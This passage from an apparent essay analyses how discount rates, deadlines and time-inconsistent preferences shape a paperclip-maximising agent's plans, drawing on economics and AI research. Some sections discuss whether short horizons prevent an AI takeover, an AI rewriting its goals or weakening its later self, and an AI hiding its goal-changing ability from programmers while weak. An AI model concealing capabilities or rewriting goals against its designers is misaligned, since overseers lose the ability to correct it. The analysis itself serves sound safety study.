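By the rule for a single upgrade, the discount rate r has to exceed (ln m)/d to rule out a scheme that multiplies output by m after a delay d. For a factor of 10^30 after half a year, that is about 138 a year, which means a half-life of less than 1.8 days. A half-life of one month would be far too long. The scheme would take six half-lives, so the agent would divide its value by 64, and a factor of more than 10^28 would remain.

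If capacity grows at a steady rate k, the discount rate r must be at least k to stop the agent from improving first. This means the half-life, (ln 2)/r, must be no longer than the time capacity takes to double, (ln 2)/k. A half-life of one day would stop an agent that needs a month to double its capacity, but not one that can double it every hour, perhaps by copying its own software onto more computers. That agent would go through 100 doublings in about four days, while discounting reduced the value of the result by a factor of only about 18.

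Designers would therefore need to know how fast the agent could grow before they set its half-life, and they are unlikely to know this about a prototype. A half-life that is slightly too long may not give even partial protection. If k is 0.5 and the deadline is 100 years away, an agent with a discount rate r of 0.45 still spends almost 95 years growing. It gives up growth only when r gets extremely close to k.

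The proposal also works only if the agent must give something up to grow. One reply pointed out that if the agent can start a long plan without giving anything up, it will do so, because discounting makes the distant gain small but not zero. The same reply suggested that an agent could make paperclips and gain more power at the same time, with little loss of either. In the factory model, making paperclips and growing use the same capacity. If they didn't, the agent would grow at any discount rate.

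Plans with a short horizon can do harm too. The same commenter worried about a chain of plans, each designed to make as many paperclips as possible in the next few minutes. Another objection was that the AI might throw a brick because it wanted to throw one, without caring that the brick would hit someone two seconds later. EulersApprentice accepted this, but argued that a thrown brick was better than an AI patient enough to take over the world, and that it would show the designers what was wrong with the goal. This is a reasonable answer if an impatient AI can do nothing worse than throw bricks, but a more capable one might do a great deal of damage in a few minutes.

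One commenter doubted that the discounting would last, expecting any competent AI to notice that it was interfering with its goals and remove it. EulersApprentice replied that the discounting is part of the goal. An AI that cares about results now would not make itself more patient, because it would then get fewer results now. This reply is good if the AI discounts at a constant rate, but it assumes that the designers can choose the AI's goal. A commenter in a related discussion noted that nobody knows how to make sure that a trained system adopts a time limit as part of its goal.

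A discount rate high enough to rule out a takeover would also rule out most long projects, which limits the useful work such an AI could do. One suggestion was to change the rewards along with the horizon, so that a short-sighted system behaves like a well-intentioned one that looks far ahead.

The maximum principle shows that this can work. Suppose an agent cares only about the present moment, and its designers reward it for its current output plus p for each unit of capacity it adds, where p is the shadow value from the ten-year plan. The agent will follow the ten-year plan exactly and make nothing for eight years. This approach is risky because a short half-life doesn't prevent long schemes if the rewards already take the distant future into account.

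### The plans compared

The table lists the best plan under each wording for a factory that starts at 1,000 paperclips a year with a growth rate of 0.5. Any deadline is ten years away.

| Goal | Length of the production phase | Switch | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many as possible now | the whole horizon, if shorter than 1/k | produce from the start | about 83 in the first month |
| As many as possible by T | 1/k | year 8 | about 109,200 paperclips |
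| Paperclips count for each year they exist | 2/k | year 6 | about 80,300 paperclips, or 160,700 paperclip-years |
| Later paperclips count for less, r = 0.25 | −ln(1 − r/k)/r, or 2.8 years | year 7.2 | about 102,900 paperclips |
| Later paperclips count for less, r = 0.45 | −ln(1 − r/k)/r, or 5.1 years | year 4.9 | about 58,800 paperclips |
| Later paperclips count for less, r = 0.5 or more | the whole period | produce from the start | 10,000 paperclips |
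| 100,000 as soon as possible | 1/k | year 7.8, at a capacity of kN | order complete after 9.8 years |
| An output of 50,000 a year as soon as possible | none | reinvest until year 7.8 | target rate reached, no paperclips made on the way |

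## Goals with no end date

An agent with a deadline has to stop growing at some point to leave time to use what it has built, but without a deadline there is always time left. Suppose that the factory makes 1,000 paperclips a year, has a growth rate k of 0.5 and can run and grow for ever, and that its owner wants as many paperclips as possible without naming a date.

### Why no switch date is best

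It is easiest to start with an agent that discounts, because its totals can be finite. If it discounts at a rate r, reinvests everything until time s and then produces for ever, its discounted total is

x(0)e^((k − r)s)/r.

| Switch | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| produce from the start | 4,000 | 2,000 | about 1,670 |
| year 10 | about 48,700 | 2,000 | about 610 |
| year 20 | about 593,700 | 2,000 | about 230 |
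| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If r is greater than k, the agent should produce at once, just as it should with a deadline. If r equals k, the loss from a year of waiting and the gain from a year of growth cancel out, so the agent is indifferent between switch dates as long as it eventually switches.

If r is less than k, waiting longer always increases the total value. With r at 0.25, a year's delay multiplies capacity by 1.65 and reduces the value of everything the agent makes afterwards by 22%, so the total rises by 28%. The percentage gain is the same in year 1,000 as in year 1. There is therefore no best date to switch, because a later one is always better. But an agent that keeps postponing the switch never makes a paperclip, which is worse than switching on any date.

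The agent also cannot find a best plan by imagining a deadline and moving it later and later. The production phase stays at 2.8 years, so as the deadline moves later, the best total keeps growing while the best plan gets closer to the plan that makes nothing.

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock published a puzzle with the same structure, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. The owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever, has to decide when to drink it. Whichever day she picks, the wine would have been better a day later, but if she never opens the bottle, she gets no wine. *The Doubling Box*, a puzzle from LessWrong, replaces the wine with a sealed box whose contents double every day until its immortal owner opens it.

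These puzzles don't depend on time. Someone who could name any whole number and receive that many paperclips would have no best choice, because there is no largest number. But when the choice can be delayed, a maximiser can also end up with nothing by putting it off one day at a time.

### Comparing infinite totals

The agent could also produce and reinvest at the same time. Suppose it discounts at 0.25 and always reinvests half its capacity. Its output starts at 500 a year and grows at a rate of 0.25, which exactly offsets the discounting. Each year adds 500 to the discounted total, so the total is infinite.

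Always reinvesting 60% also gives an infinite total, as do infinitely many other plans. If the agent doesn't discount, even running the old factory for ever without improving it gives an infinite total. The agent therefore can't use the totals to choose the best of these plans.

Economists deal with this by comparing running totals. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion, which ranks one endless plan above another if its running total stays ahead from some date onwards. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount can switch to production at year 8 or year 9. Switching at year 8 yields about 54,600 paperclips a year, and switching at year 9 yields about 90,000. The later switch starts behind, but its running total takes the lead about two and a half years after year 8 and stays ahead. The rule for a single upgrade applies here too, with a year's closure multiplying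 output by 1.65.

The overtaking criterion therefore ranks every switch date above all earlier ones and ranks never switching last. The same pattern appears when an agent reinvests a constant share of its capacity. An agent that reinvests 99% makes far fewer paperclips at first than one that reinvests 90%, but its running total is higher after about 53 years. A share closer to 100% always produces a larger total eventually, but a share of exactly 100% produces no paperclips. The criterion ranks all these plans, but none of them is the best.

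The criterion can't rank some plans. Suppose one machine makes a paperclip on days 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another on days 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on. The first is ahead after day 1, the second after day 3 and the first again after day 5. Neither ever takes the lead for good, and they never stay level, so the criterion can't rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

Such gaps can be filled in theory. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, notes that there are proofs that some complete ranking treats all generations equally. But the proofs rely on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that can establish that something exists without showing how to construct it. Nobody can write the ranking down, so an agent could not use it to choose a plan.

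The alternative is to score each plan with a number. *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) reports the economist Peter Diamond's 1965 result that such a score must discount later generations if it always goes up when one generation gains and none loses, and if small changes to a plan change it only slightly.

### Hutter's lazy agents

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains a similar example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". Hutter imagines an agent that can take s² days of holiday after working for s days in a row. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work.

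If the agent lives for m days, its best plan is to do all its work first, for s days, where s + s² = m. An agent with 110 days works for 10 and collects a reward on each of the other 100. Splitting up the work earns less. If the agent alternated between two days of work and four days off, it would collect a reward on only two thirds of its days, for a total of about 73.

A longer life makes the best plan look even better. With 10,100 days, the agent works for 100 and has 10,000 days of holiday, or 99% of its life. To extend the model to an agent that lives for ever, Hutter has it choose the action that would be best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. On any given day, that action is to work, because if the lifetime is long enough, the working phase is not over yet. So the agent works every day and its total reward is zero. (The heading is a little odd, since this agent does nothing but work.)

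Hutter expects that an agent that didn't know the rule about holidays in advance, and had to learn how its world works, would find the rule after some experimenting and then behave in the same way.

He considers maximising the average reward per day instead of the total, but objects that an average over infinite time doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period. An agent could work for one day and rest for one, then work for two and rest for four, then work for three and rest for nine, and so on, and its average would approach the maximum of 1. The average would still approach 1 if the agent wasted the first million years. Averaging fails more completely in the factory, because switching later also leads to a higher average output.

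Discounting that weakens over time doesn't help the factory either. Hutter discusses discounts that weight a reward at time t in proportion to 1/t raised to a power slightly above 1, so that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. These keep the total finite if the reward at each step has a fixed upper limit, as it does in his model, but the factory's output has no such limit. If a paperclip made in year t counted 1/t² as much as one made in year 1, the total from switching to production in year s would be proportional to e^(ks)/s, which rises without limit after year 2.

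Hutter thought the choice of horizon might matter little as long as the number was large and simple, such as 2^(2^16) steps, or might turn out to be a central problem for any AI system that plans. He conjectured that an infinite horizon leads to correct behaviour in worlds where actions don't have such long-range effects as in the holiday example. Actions in the factory do have such effects, so an agent with a horizon of 2^(2^16) years would make all its paperclips in the last two years.

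### Ramsey's bliss

Economists faced this problem when they asked how much a country should save. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered a community that lasts forever and wants to maximise its total enjoyment over all time. He called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and a result of weak imagination. Because he refused to discount, the totals of enjoyment in his problem were infinite.

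He solved this by measuring how far enjoyment falls short of a maximum. He assumed that the community's enjoyment has a highest rate, which it can reach or at least get as close to as it likes, and called this rate bliss. Bliss might exist because more capital would eventually add nothing to income or leisure, or because people can only enjoy so much. If enjoyment approaches bliss quickly enough, the total shortfall over all time is finite, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest.

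Ramsey's rule for saving is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the current shortfall from bliss. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple argument for it. Suppose a community saves £300 a year. If it spends one pound more this year, it will take 1/300 of a year longer to reach the position it would otherwise have reached by the end of the year. This delays its whole approach to bliss by 1/300 of a year, and the loss from the delay is 1/300 of the current annual shortfall. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the value of the extra pound.

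In Ramsey's illustration, a family that spends £200 a year gets 3 units of enjoyment, which is 5 short of bliss at 8 units. An extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit. Dividing the shortfall by this gives £300, so a family with an income of £500 should save 60% of it. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest, but the family still spends 40% of its income.

### Why diminishing value doesn't help the paperclip maximiser

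The factory can have an endless best plan too, if its owner's goal resembles Ramsey's. Suppose that producing at a rate c is worth

c^(1 − η)/(1 − η)

at each moment. The number η measures how quickly extra output loses value. When η is 0, the goal is linear, as for the paperclip maximiser. When η is 2, the value is −1/c, which is always negative but rises towards zero as output grows. Zero is then bliss, and the shortfall at each moment is 1/c.

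If the agent always reinvests the same share u and doesn't discount, its output is (1 − u)x(0)e^(kut), and the total shortfall over all time comes to

1/(kx(0)u(1 − u)).

The total shortfall is smallest when u, the fraction the agent reinvests, is 1/2. If the agent reinvested a quarter or three quarters instead, the shortfall would be a third larger. If it reinvested nothing, output would never grow and the shortfall would be infinite.

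Ramsey's rule gives the same answer without assuming that the share is constant. The shortfall is 1/c and an extra paperclip is worth 1/c², so the amount reinvested must equal c, the amount produced. The factory starts at 500 paperclips a year, and after about 2.8 years it passes the 1,000 a year it could have made without growing. For other values of η above 1, the best share to reinvest is 1/η. This share doesn't depend on the growth rate k, a feature of his rule that Ramsey found remarkable.

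This solution needs one more condition because there is no deadline to work backwards from. Output grows at the rate k/η on the best plan, but also on many others. For example, the agent could start at 400 paperclips a year and increase output at that same rate. That would require an initial capacity of only 800, so the other 200 units would keep growing for ever without being used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a plan to throwing away part of the capital at the start. To exclude it, economists add a transversality condition, which replaces the condition that the shadow value p is zero at the deadline. In this example, px has to shrink towards zero, so that the agent doesn't build up valuable capacity that it never uses.

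As η falls towards 1, the best share, 1/η, rises towards 100%. When η is 1 or less, there is no best plan without discounting. Each extra paperclip may still be worth less than the one before, but its worth does not fall fast enough to limit the total value of output, so there is no bliss from which to measure a shortfall.

With discounting, the best share is (k − r)/(ηk) when r is between 0 and k, provided that r is also greater than k(1 − η), which keeps the share below 1. If η is 1/2 and k is 0.5, for example, the agent has to discount at more than 0.25 a year. As η falls to zero, which is the paperclip maximiser's case, the required discount rate rises to k.

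These formulas can also give extreme answers when a best plan exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies them to an economy with a 5% return on investment, using assumptions from three economists who wrote about climate change. With William Nordhaus's values, an η of 1 and a discount rate of 3%, the economy should save 40% of its output. With William Cline's, an η of 1.5 and no discounting, it should save 67%. With Nicholas Stern's, an η of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1%, it should save 98%, however poor it is at the start.

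A paperclip maximiser whose goal has no end date would have a best plan if the goal included a ceiling on the rate of output. Suppose the owner values every paperclip equally up to a million a year and places no value on output above that. The agent should then reinvest everything for about 13.8 years, until its capacity reaches a million a year, and produce at that rate for ever. Any paperclip it made earlier would delay reaching the ceiling, and the delay would reduce later output by more than one paperclip.

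A limit on the final total doesn't guarantee that there is a best plan. *The Doubling Box* considers a case where the value of the contents approaches a fixed maximum of, say, 10. The owner still gains a little by waiting another day, so there is still no best day to open the box. In Ramsey's problem, delay increases the total loss because every moment below bliss adds to it, whereas the owner of the box loses nothing by waiting unless she never opens it.

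For a best plan to exist, resources must also be able to grow. The economist David Gale gave the example of a cake that never spoils and never grows. If each extra slice eaten on a given day is worth less than the one before, the best division would have to be equal. But dividing the cake equally over endless days leaves nothing for any day, which is the worst possible division.

### Koopmans and the postponed splurge

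In Ramsey's problem, the population is constant. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, let it grow at a steady rate. He replaced bliss with the golden rule, the highest consumption per person that an economy can sustain indefinitely, and measured plans against that.

*Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans's Nobel lecture (1975), describes an economy with diminishing returns to capital, so growth in capital per person eventually stops being worthwhile. In the simplest case, with a constant population, the best plan leads to the capital stock at which the return on further investment equals the discount rate. The lower the discount rate, the more people give up at the start and the more their descendants consume. In the factory, the return on reinvestment is k at any size, so it never falls to the discount rate, r.

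When the population is growing, whether a best plan exists depends on how the planner counts people. Koopmans found that if the planner adds up the average person's welfare in each period, regardless of how many people are alive, the lowest discount rate at which a best plan exists is zero. If the planner instead weights each period by its population, the discount rate must be at least the rate of population growth, so no best plan exists when everyone who will ever live gets equal weight. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

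He called the difficulty "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". As Shiell explains it, a generation that saves can leave capital for its descendants to spend all at once. The later they spend it, the more of them there are to enjoy it, so the planner can make the benefit as large as desired by postponing the splurge. But a further delay is always better, so the splurge never comes. Population growth has the same effect here as growing capacity has in the factory.

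Imposing a deadline would lead to a splurge, but at an arbitrary time. Koopmans considers a planner who insists on a discount rate of zero and gets a best plan by looking only a century ahead. Consumption is then concentrated towards the end of the century, as people use up the capital. Ramsey had found the same pattern for a person with a long but limited life, who first saves and later spends heavily, which Ramsey called "splashing".

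Shiell instead proposes that the planner consider only plans in which consumption never declines. This rules out saving for a splurge, because consumption would have to fall afterwards. Later generations can then consume no more than the golden rule allows, and a best plan exists without discounting. The restriction works because Koopmans's economy has a highest sustainable level of consumption per person. It would not help with the factory, because an agent that grows until some date and then produces for ever never reduces its output. All those plans would still be allowed, and switching to production later would still be better.

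A participant in the discussion of Koopmans's paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* accepted the mathematics but thought it was a fallacy to draw conclusions about preferences from whether a best plan exists. The participant argued that if time also stretched back without a beginning, a stationary economy would have no best plan with a positive discount rate either. That would leave only a rate of zero, so people would have no choice about how to value the future.

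An owner who values all paperclips equally, whenever they are made, isn't making a mistake just because no plan is best. She can still rank many plans by this goal, and producing from year 8 is clearly better than never producing. But she can't tell the agent to find the maximum, because there isn't one.

### Would a maximiser really wait for ever?

Rendall's *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge* (2018) argues that people who tried to maximise undiscounted welfare could never get trapped in endless saving. One reason, given in Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, is that a moral rule has to apply to everyone in a similar position. If we ought to invest nearly all our income, so should every later generation. That would keep everyone poor for ever, so no plausible theory could require it.

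He is right that the goal itself doesn't favour endless saving. An agent that compares whole plans will reject never producing, because it yields nothing. But this doesn't determine which plan the agent should choose instead. Suppose it takes up Rendall's idea and considers only rules it could follow every year. It can rule out reinvesting everything, but reinvesting 99% does better in the long run than 90%, and 99.9% does better still.

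An agent that doesn't compare whole plans can still put off producing for ever by repeating the same calculation. Each January, it calculates that growing for one more year and then producing is better than producing at once. That is correct only if the agent starts producing the next January, but when that month comes it makes the same calculation and delays again. Whether an agent can rely on its later choices is a separate problem, known as the procrastination paradox when the agent has to trust its successors.

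Rendall also doubts that investment pays off for so long. He asks whether we would be much better off today if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. The doubt is reasonable for economies, and it would apply to the factory if growth at a constant rate for ever is impossible. It doesn't resolve the paradox for an agent that can keep growing.

For Rendall, the real difficulty is that nobody can foresee when the world will end, and without that date, the goal doesn't determine how much to save. In the factory example, an agent that plans for a hundred years but gets only ten makes no paperclips at all. Rendall considers discounting a defensible response to this uncertainty, but only when combined with a rule against risking catastrophe.

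### Binding itself to a date

The agent could avoid waiting for ever by committing to a date to start production, for example by building machines that switch over automatically. An agent that discounts at 0.25 and commits to year 100 gets a discounted total of about 288 trillion paperclips. An agent with the same goal and factory that decides afresh each January may get none. It never chooses its whole series of actions at once, and waiting another year looks right each time it decides.

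But binding itself to a date doesn't help the agent choose the date. Year 101 would give it 28% more than year 100, and that is as good a reason to choose a later date before binding itself as it is to wait afterwards. Any date it settles on will be arbitrary. Its goal favours a later date throughout, so it will still prefer to wait when year 100 arrives, and the binding will have to stop it from doing so.

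*An optimal stopping paradox*, a forum post, presents a similar puzzle. A company's value grows by the same amount every year, but the company has a constant risk of shutting down, and the owner has to decide when to sell. The post claims that the owner faces the same choice at every moment and so will wait for ever. It mentions sticking to an earlier decision as one of several possible replies, but describes it as unsatisfactory.

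The post's conclusion is wrong for this company. If the risk is 10% a year, the owner should sell after ten years. By then the company is worth ten years' growth, so a 10% risk means an expected loss of one year's growth each year, which is as much as the company gains. After that, waiting costs more than it brings in. The owner doesn't need to bind herself to the date, because when it comes she will want to sell. If the company instead grew by a constant percentage higher than the risk, she would have no best date, and the conclusion would hold.

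### Accepting a good enough plan

If there is no best plan, an agent could look for one that is good enough. An agent that discounts at 0.25 and would be satisfied with a discounted total of a million paperclips could switch to production after about 22 years. If it wanted a billion, it would have to wait about 50 years. The switching date depends entirely on the total the agent would accept, and the original goal doesn't specify that total.

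The agent can't settle for a plan that is nearly as good as possible, such as one within 1% of the maximum, because the possible totals have no upper limit and so there is no maximum to get close to. That standard does work for the owner of a doubling box whose value approaches 10. She can open the box as soon as its contents are worth 9.9, knowing that she could never gain more than another 0.1 by waiting.

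If switching after 22 years is good enough, so is switching after 23, or after 1,000. An agent that only has to meet the standard therefore has no reason to start as soon as it can, and could put off production year after year. To prevent this, the owner would have to add that she wants the paperclips as soon as possible. If she orders a fixed number on those terms, the agent again has a best plan, and it spends the last two years (1/k) making them.

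## Agents that revise their plans as time passes

The factory's owner might ask for as many paperclips as possible "in the next ten years". This could mean the ten years up to a fixed date, or ten years from whatever day the agent is planning on. With a growth rate k of 0.5, an agent with a fixed date switches to production at year 8 and makes about 109,200 paperclips, while an agent that always counts ten years from the present never makes any.

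Both agents start with the same plan. A day later, the agent with the fixed date has one day less, so its planned switch is one day closer. The agent with the moving window still has ten full years ahead of it, so its best switch is still eight years away. This repeats every day. After ten years, its factory could make about 148,400 paperclips a year, but the agent still plans to start production in eight years.

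An agent with a shorter window can therefore make more paperclips. One that always looks one month ahead chooses to produce immediately each time it plans, so it makes 1,000 paperclips a year for ever.

The agent's output also depends on how much of each plan it carries out. If it planned once every ten years and followed each plan to the end, it would make about 109,200 paperclips in the first decade and almost six million in the second. Kaganovich (1985), in *Efficiency of Sliding Plans in a Linear Model with Time-Dependent Technology*, studied a planner who draws up a long plan of fixed length, carries out only the first year and then plans again. In the factory, the first year of a ten-year plan never includes any production, so an agent that replanned this way every year would make no paperclips.

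The failure is less complete if each extra paperclip made at the same moment is worth less than the last. If the agent values output at the square root of the production rate, its ten-year plan starts by using about 0.9% of capacity for production. An agent that makes a new ten-year plan every day stays at that percentage forever. It makes about 2,600 paperclips in the first ten years, while a factory that never improved would make 10,000.

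### Which preferences are time-consistent

Preferences are time-consistent if the agent, on reaching a later date, still wants to follow its earlier plan. Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which ways of weighting the future have this property. They let the agent use different weights at different ages. If w_a(t) is the weight that the agent at age a gives to a reward at time t, its preferences are time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when

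w_a(t) = α_a w_0(t)

for all t from a onwards. The number α_a can change with the agent's age but not with t. The agent may come to care more or less about the future as a whole, but if a reward in year 6 counted twice as much as one in year 7 at the start, it must still count twice as much in year 5.

To see why, suppose that the relative weight the agent gives to two dates does change. Take a reward on each date, sized so that the agent is indifferent between them at the start. Once the weights have shifted, it will prefer one of them. Making that reward slightly smaller would lead the agent to prefer the other one at the start and still switch later.

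A fixed deadline meets the condition, because dates before it always count fully and dates after it never count. A moving window doesn't, because the day just beyond it counts for nothing today, but tomorrow that day will count as much as any other day in the window.

Geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, also meets the condition. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, it is the only method that does. As a day passes, rewards that were two and three days away become one and two days away. Their relative weight stays the same only if the weight falls by the same factor from day 1 to day 2 as from day 2 to day 3, and so on for every later day. Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955, and Tyson (2007) notes that economists still mostly study time inconsistency in Strotz's framework.

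A discount rate that varies over time doesn't by itself create inconsistency, as Rasmusen points out in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*. An agent could apply a rate of 30% to 2030 and 5% to 2031 and never change its plans, provided each rate stays fixed to its calendar year. Its plans can change if it instead applies 30% to whichever year is current and 5% to the year after.

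Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a moving window leaves an agent with no reward at all. The agent may collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always prefers the slightly larger reward at the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent that counts each step 90% as much as the one before collects 3/4 at the third step, because every later reward is worth less to it after discounting.

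Programs that play board games often look a fixed number of moves ahead, so they use a moving window too. Lattimore and Hutter think this seldom causes serious trouble because few games reward waiting in this way.

They also prove that small departures from time consistency, such as rounding errors, can reduce the agent's total reward only slightly. The same is true of ignoring everything beyond a very distant horizon, if the agent also discounts geometrically. But the proof assumes an upper limit on the reward at each step, and the factory's output has none. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.25 a year and ignores everything more than 1,000 years ahead. Discounting alone would give those later years almost no weight, yet the agent always plans to switch from improving to producing in about 997 years.

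### Hyperbolic discounting

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + κt). The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and κ sets how quickly it falls.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example with κ equal to 1 per day. On Monday, an agent considers a choice it will face on Tuesday between $16 that day and $30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the $16 is worth $8 to it and the $30 is worth $10, so it hopes to wait. On Tuesday, the $16 is worth $16 and the $30 is worth $15, so it takes the $16.

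In the factory, hyperbolic discounting can have the opposite effect to a moving window. Suppose the agent has a fixed ten-year deadline and κ is 1 a year, so a paperclip a year away counts half as much as one made now and a paperclip nine years away counts a tenth. At the start, the agent plans to switch to production at about year 7.8, but it actually switches at about year 4.8.

At that point, the agent still intends to go back to improving the factory. With five years left, for example, it plans to produce for about seven weeks, improve the factory for two years, and then produce until the deadline. But it keeps putting off the return to improvement for about nine months, until too little time is left and it drops the idea. It makes about 57,200 paperclips, while its original plan would have made about 108,400.

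The factory grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. The agent discounts the immediate future at a rate of 1 a year, but anything more than a year away at less than 0.5. With about five years left, the agent therefore finds improving the factory more attractive as a plan for next year than as something to do now. With no deadline, the low discount rate on the distant future would lead the agent to postpone production for ever, as agents with stable preferences can too.

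### Agents that know they will change their minds

Economists call an agent naive if it doesn't realise that its preferences will change, and sophisticated if it does. In an example from Miller and Yampolskiy, a naive person plays video games today, expecting to clean their room tomorrow, but then plays again. A sophisticated person might clean half the room today or promise to pay a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night.

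An agent can be naive about its own future choices but well informed about everything else. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021) model savers in a growing economy who keep revising how much they will consume. In one version, the savers also keep revising their price forecasts. In another, they foresee prices correctly and are wrong only about their own later choices.

Lattimore and Hutter propose treating a sophisticated agent's choice as a game with a separate player for each time step. Each player picks one action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights that apply at that step. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or take 1 and let its next self choose between two continuations. The first self's weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2.

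| Rewards at the three steps | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | not available |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self prefers the sequence worth 9 to it, but the second self would choose the one worth 5 to the first. So the first self should take the 4 immediately, which is worth 8 to it.

Reasoning backwards from later choices leads to what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player has a reason to abandon when its turn comes. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists in their setting, even if the agent lives for ever, provided that either the weights have a finite sum or expected rewards fall towards zero over time.

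The factory agent with the moving window can use the same method. Suppose it decides each January whether to improve or produce for the whole year, and counts only the paperclips made in that year and the following nine. A year of improvement multiplies capacity by about 1.65. If its later selves will make A paperclips per unit of capacity during the following nine years, improving yields 1.65A and producing yields 1 + A. The agent should therefore improve if A is more than about 1.54.

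The first self could announce a timetable in which the factory produces in years 9 and 10, then in years 20 and 21, and so on every eleven years. Its later selves will keep to this timetable even though nothing binds them. In year 10 the agent produces, because its later selves will make nothing in the nine years after that. In year 11 it improves, because year 20 is now inside its window. The first self gets the 109,200 paperclips it wanted.

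But the same eleven-year cycle can begin at any point. If every self expects production in years 1, 2, 12 and 13, that timetable is also an equilibrium, and the first self gets only 2,000 paperclips. Lattimore and Hutter found the same problem with their growing reward, where the agent can settle on collecting at either odd or even steps. They suggest that the first self would pick the timetable it likes best, since it moves first, but note that there has been surprisingly little study of how the players would agree on an equilibrium. They take this as another reason to give agents time-consistent preferences.

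Foresight also keeps an agent from paying for decisions that won't last. Suppose an agent could pay a dollar today to change a choice it has scheduled for next year, and its later self could pay another dollar to change it back. A forum commenter pointed out that the agent won't make the first payment if it foresees the second.

### How an AI might bind its later self

Economists' definition of rationality allows time-inconsistent preferences, and Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence could easily have them. Its designers might choose such preferences without noticing, or it might acquire them from people. Miller and Yampolskiy think that goals that emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are.

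The last step is weak because some discount functions may be far more likely to emerge than others. Although most possible functions are inconsistent, most of those an AI would actually acquire may not be. Miller and Yampolskiy themselves note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate discounts money exponentially, which pushes towards consistency.

An AI that did have such preferences would have a motive to control its later self. It could force its later self to follow the plan. It could also leave that self with less intelligence, fewer resources or poorer information, so that it follows the plan because it knows its earlier self was the better judge. Miller and Yampolskiy warn that a weakened later self might make bad decisions, and that the method fails if the earlier self can't foresee the situations its later self will face.

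Weakening its later self is a particularly poor strategy for an agent that plans to spend eight years improving. By the time it switches to producing, its capacity is about 55 times what it was when it made the plan. If part of that growth is in its own abilities, any lock it built at the start must withstand a much more capable agent that wants to remove it.

### Replacing a moving horizon with a fixed one

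An agent that can rewrite its goal has a more direct remedy, which is to fix the date from which it discounts. A commenter in a forum discussion of discount rates imagined an agent that gives full weight to the coming year, half weight to the 99 years after it and none to anything later. If it could modify itself, it would want to replace the moving "now" in this goal with the date of the modification. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) makes the same point about hyperbolic discounting. An agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to one moment, and its discounting would then become flatter for the rest of its life.

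Miller and Yampolskiy write this as a formula. A reward t periods away originally has the weight 1/(1 + t). After the modification, its weight is 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the modification. The weight now depends on the date of the reward, not on when the agent decides, so the preferences are time-consistent.

In the factory, the effect of fixing the goal depends on how the agent valued time before. An agent that fixes its moving ten-year window on the first day turns it into a plain deadline, so it actually switches to production at year 8. After year 10, it has no reason to keep the factory running, even if its owner still wants paperclips. The hyperbolic agent improves the factory for longer after fixing its goal, because it keeps to its plan to switch at year 7.8 instead of switching early, at year 4.8.

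The agent with the moving window could put off the modification as well. If it fixes its goal tomorrow instead of today, the deadline and the switch both come a day later. By today's standard, the agent loses only about a tenth of a paperclip by waiting, because the larger factory almost makes up for the lost day. So a naive agent with even a small reason to wait will wait, and it may have the same reason the next day.

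Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons an AI might wait to change its goals. While it is still weak, it might want to hide from its programmers that it can change them. It might be in too much of a hurry to claim resources in space to take even a few nanoseconds for the change. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike them in themselves.

A fixed deadline depends on which clock measures it, because relativity makes a fast-moving traveller's clock run slower than one that stays at home. If the goal counts ten years on the agent's own clock, the agent could leave the factory running and travel at close to the speed of light, giving the factory much more than ten years.

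An agent can also become consistent without controlling its later self. As abramdemski suggests, the present self can accept that it will always discount steeply and start discounting all future dates just as steeply. The factory agent would then have a constant discount rate, and if that rate were at least k, it would produce from the start.

### The procrastination paradox

A chain of agents can also put a task off for ever when they all want exactly the same thing. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some point. It doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave it to its successor, which may be an improved version of the agent or simply the same agent one step later. The agent reasons as follows:

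1. If the agent leaves the button alone, its successor will face the same choice with the same goal.
2. The successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it doesn't press it.
3. The successor's proofs are trustworthy, because it reasons in the same way as the agent.
4. In either case the button will get pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it now.

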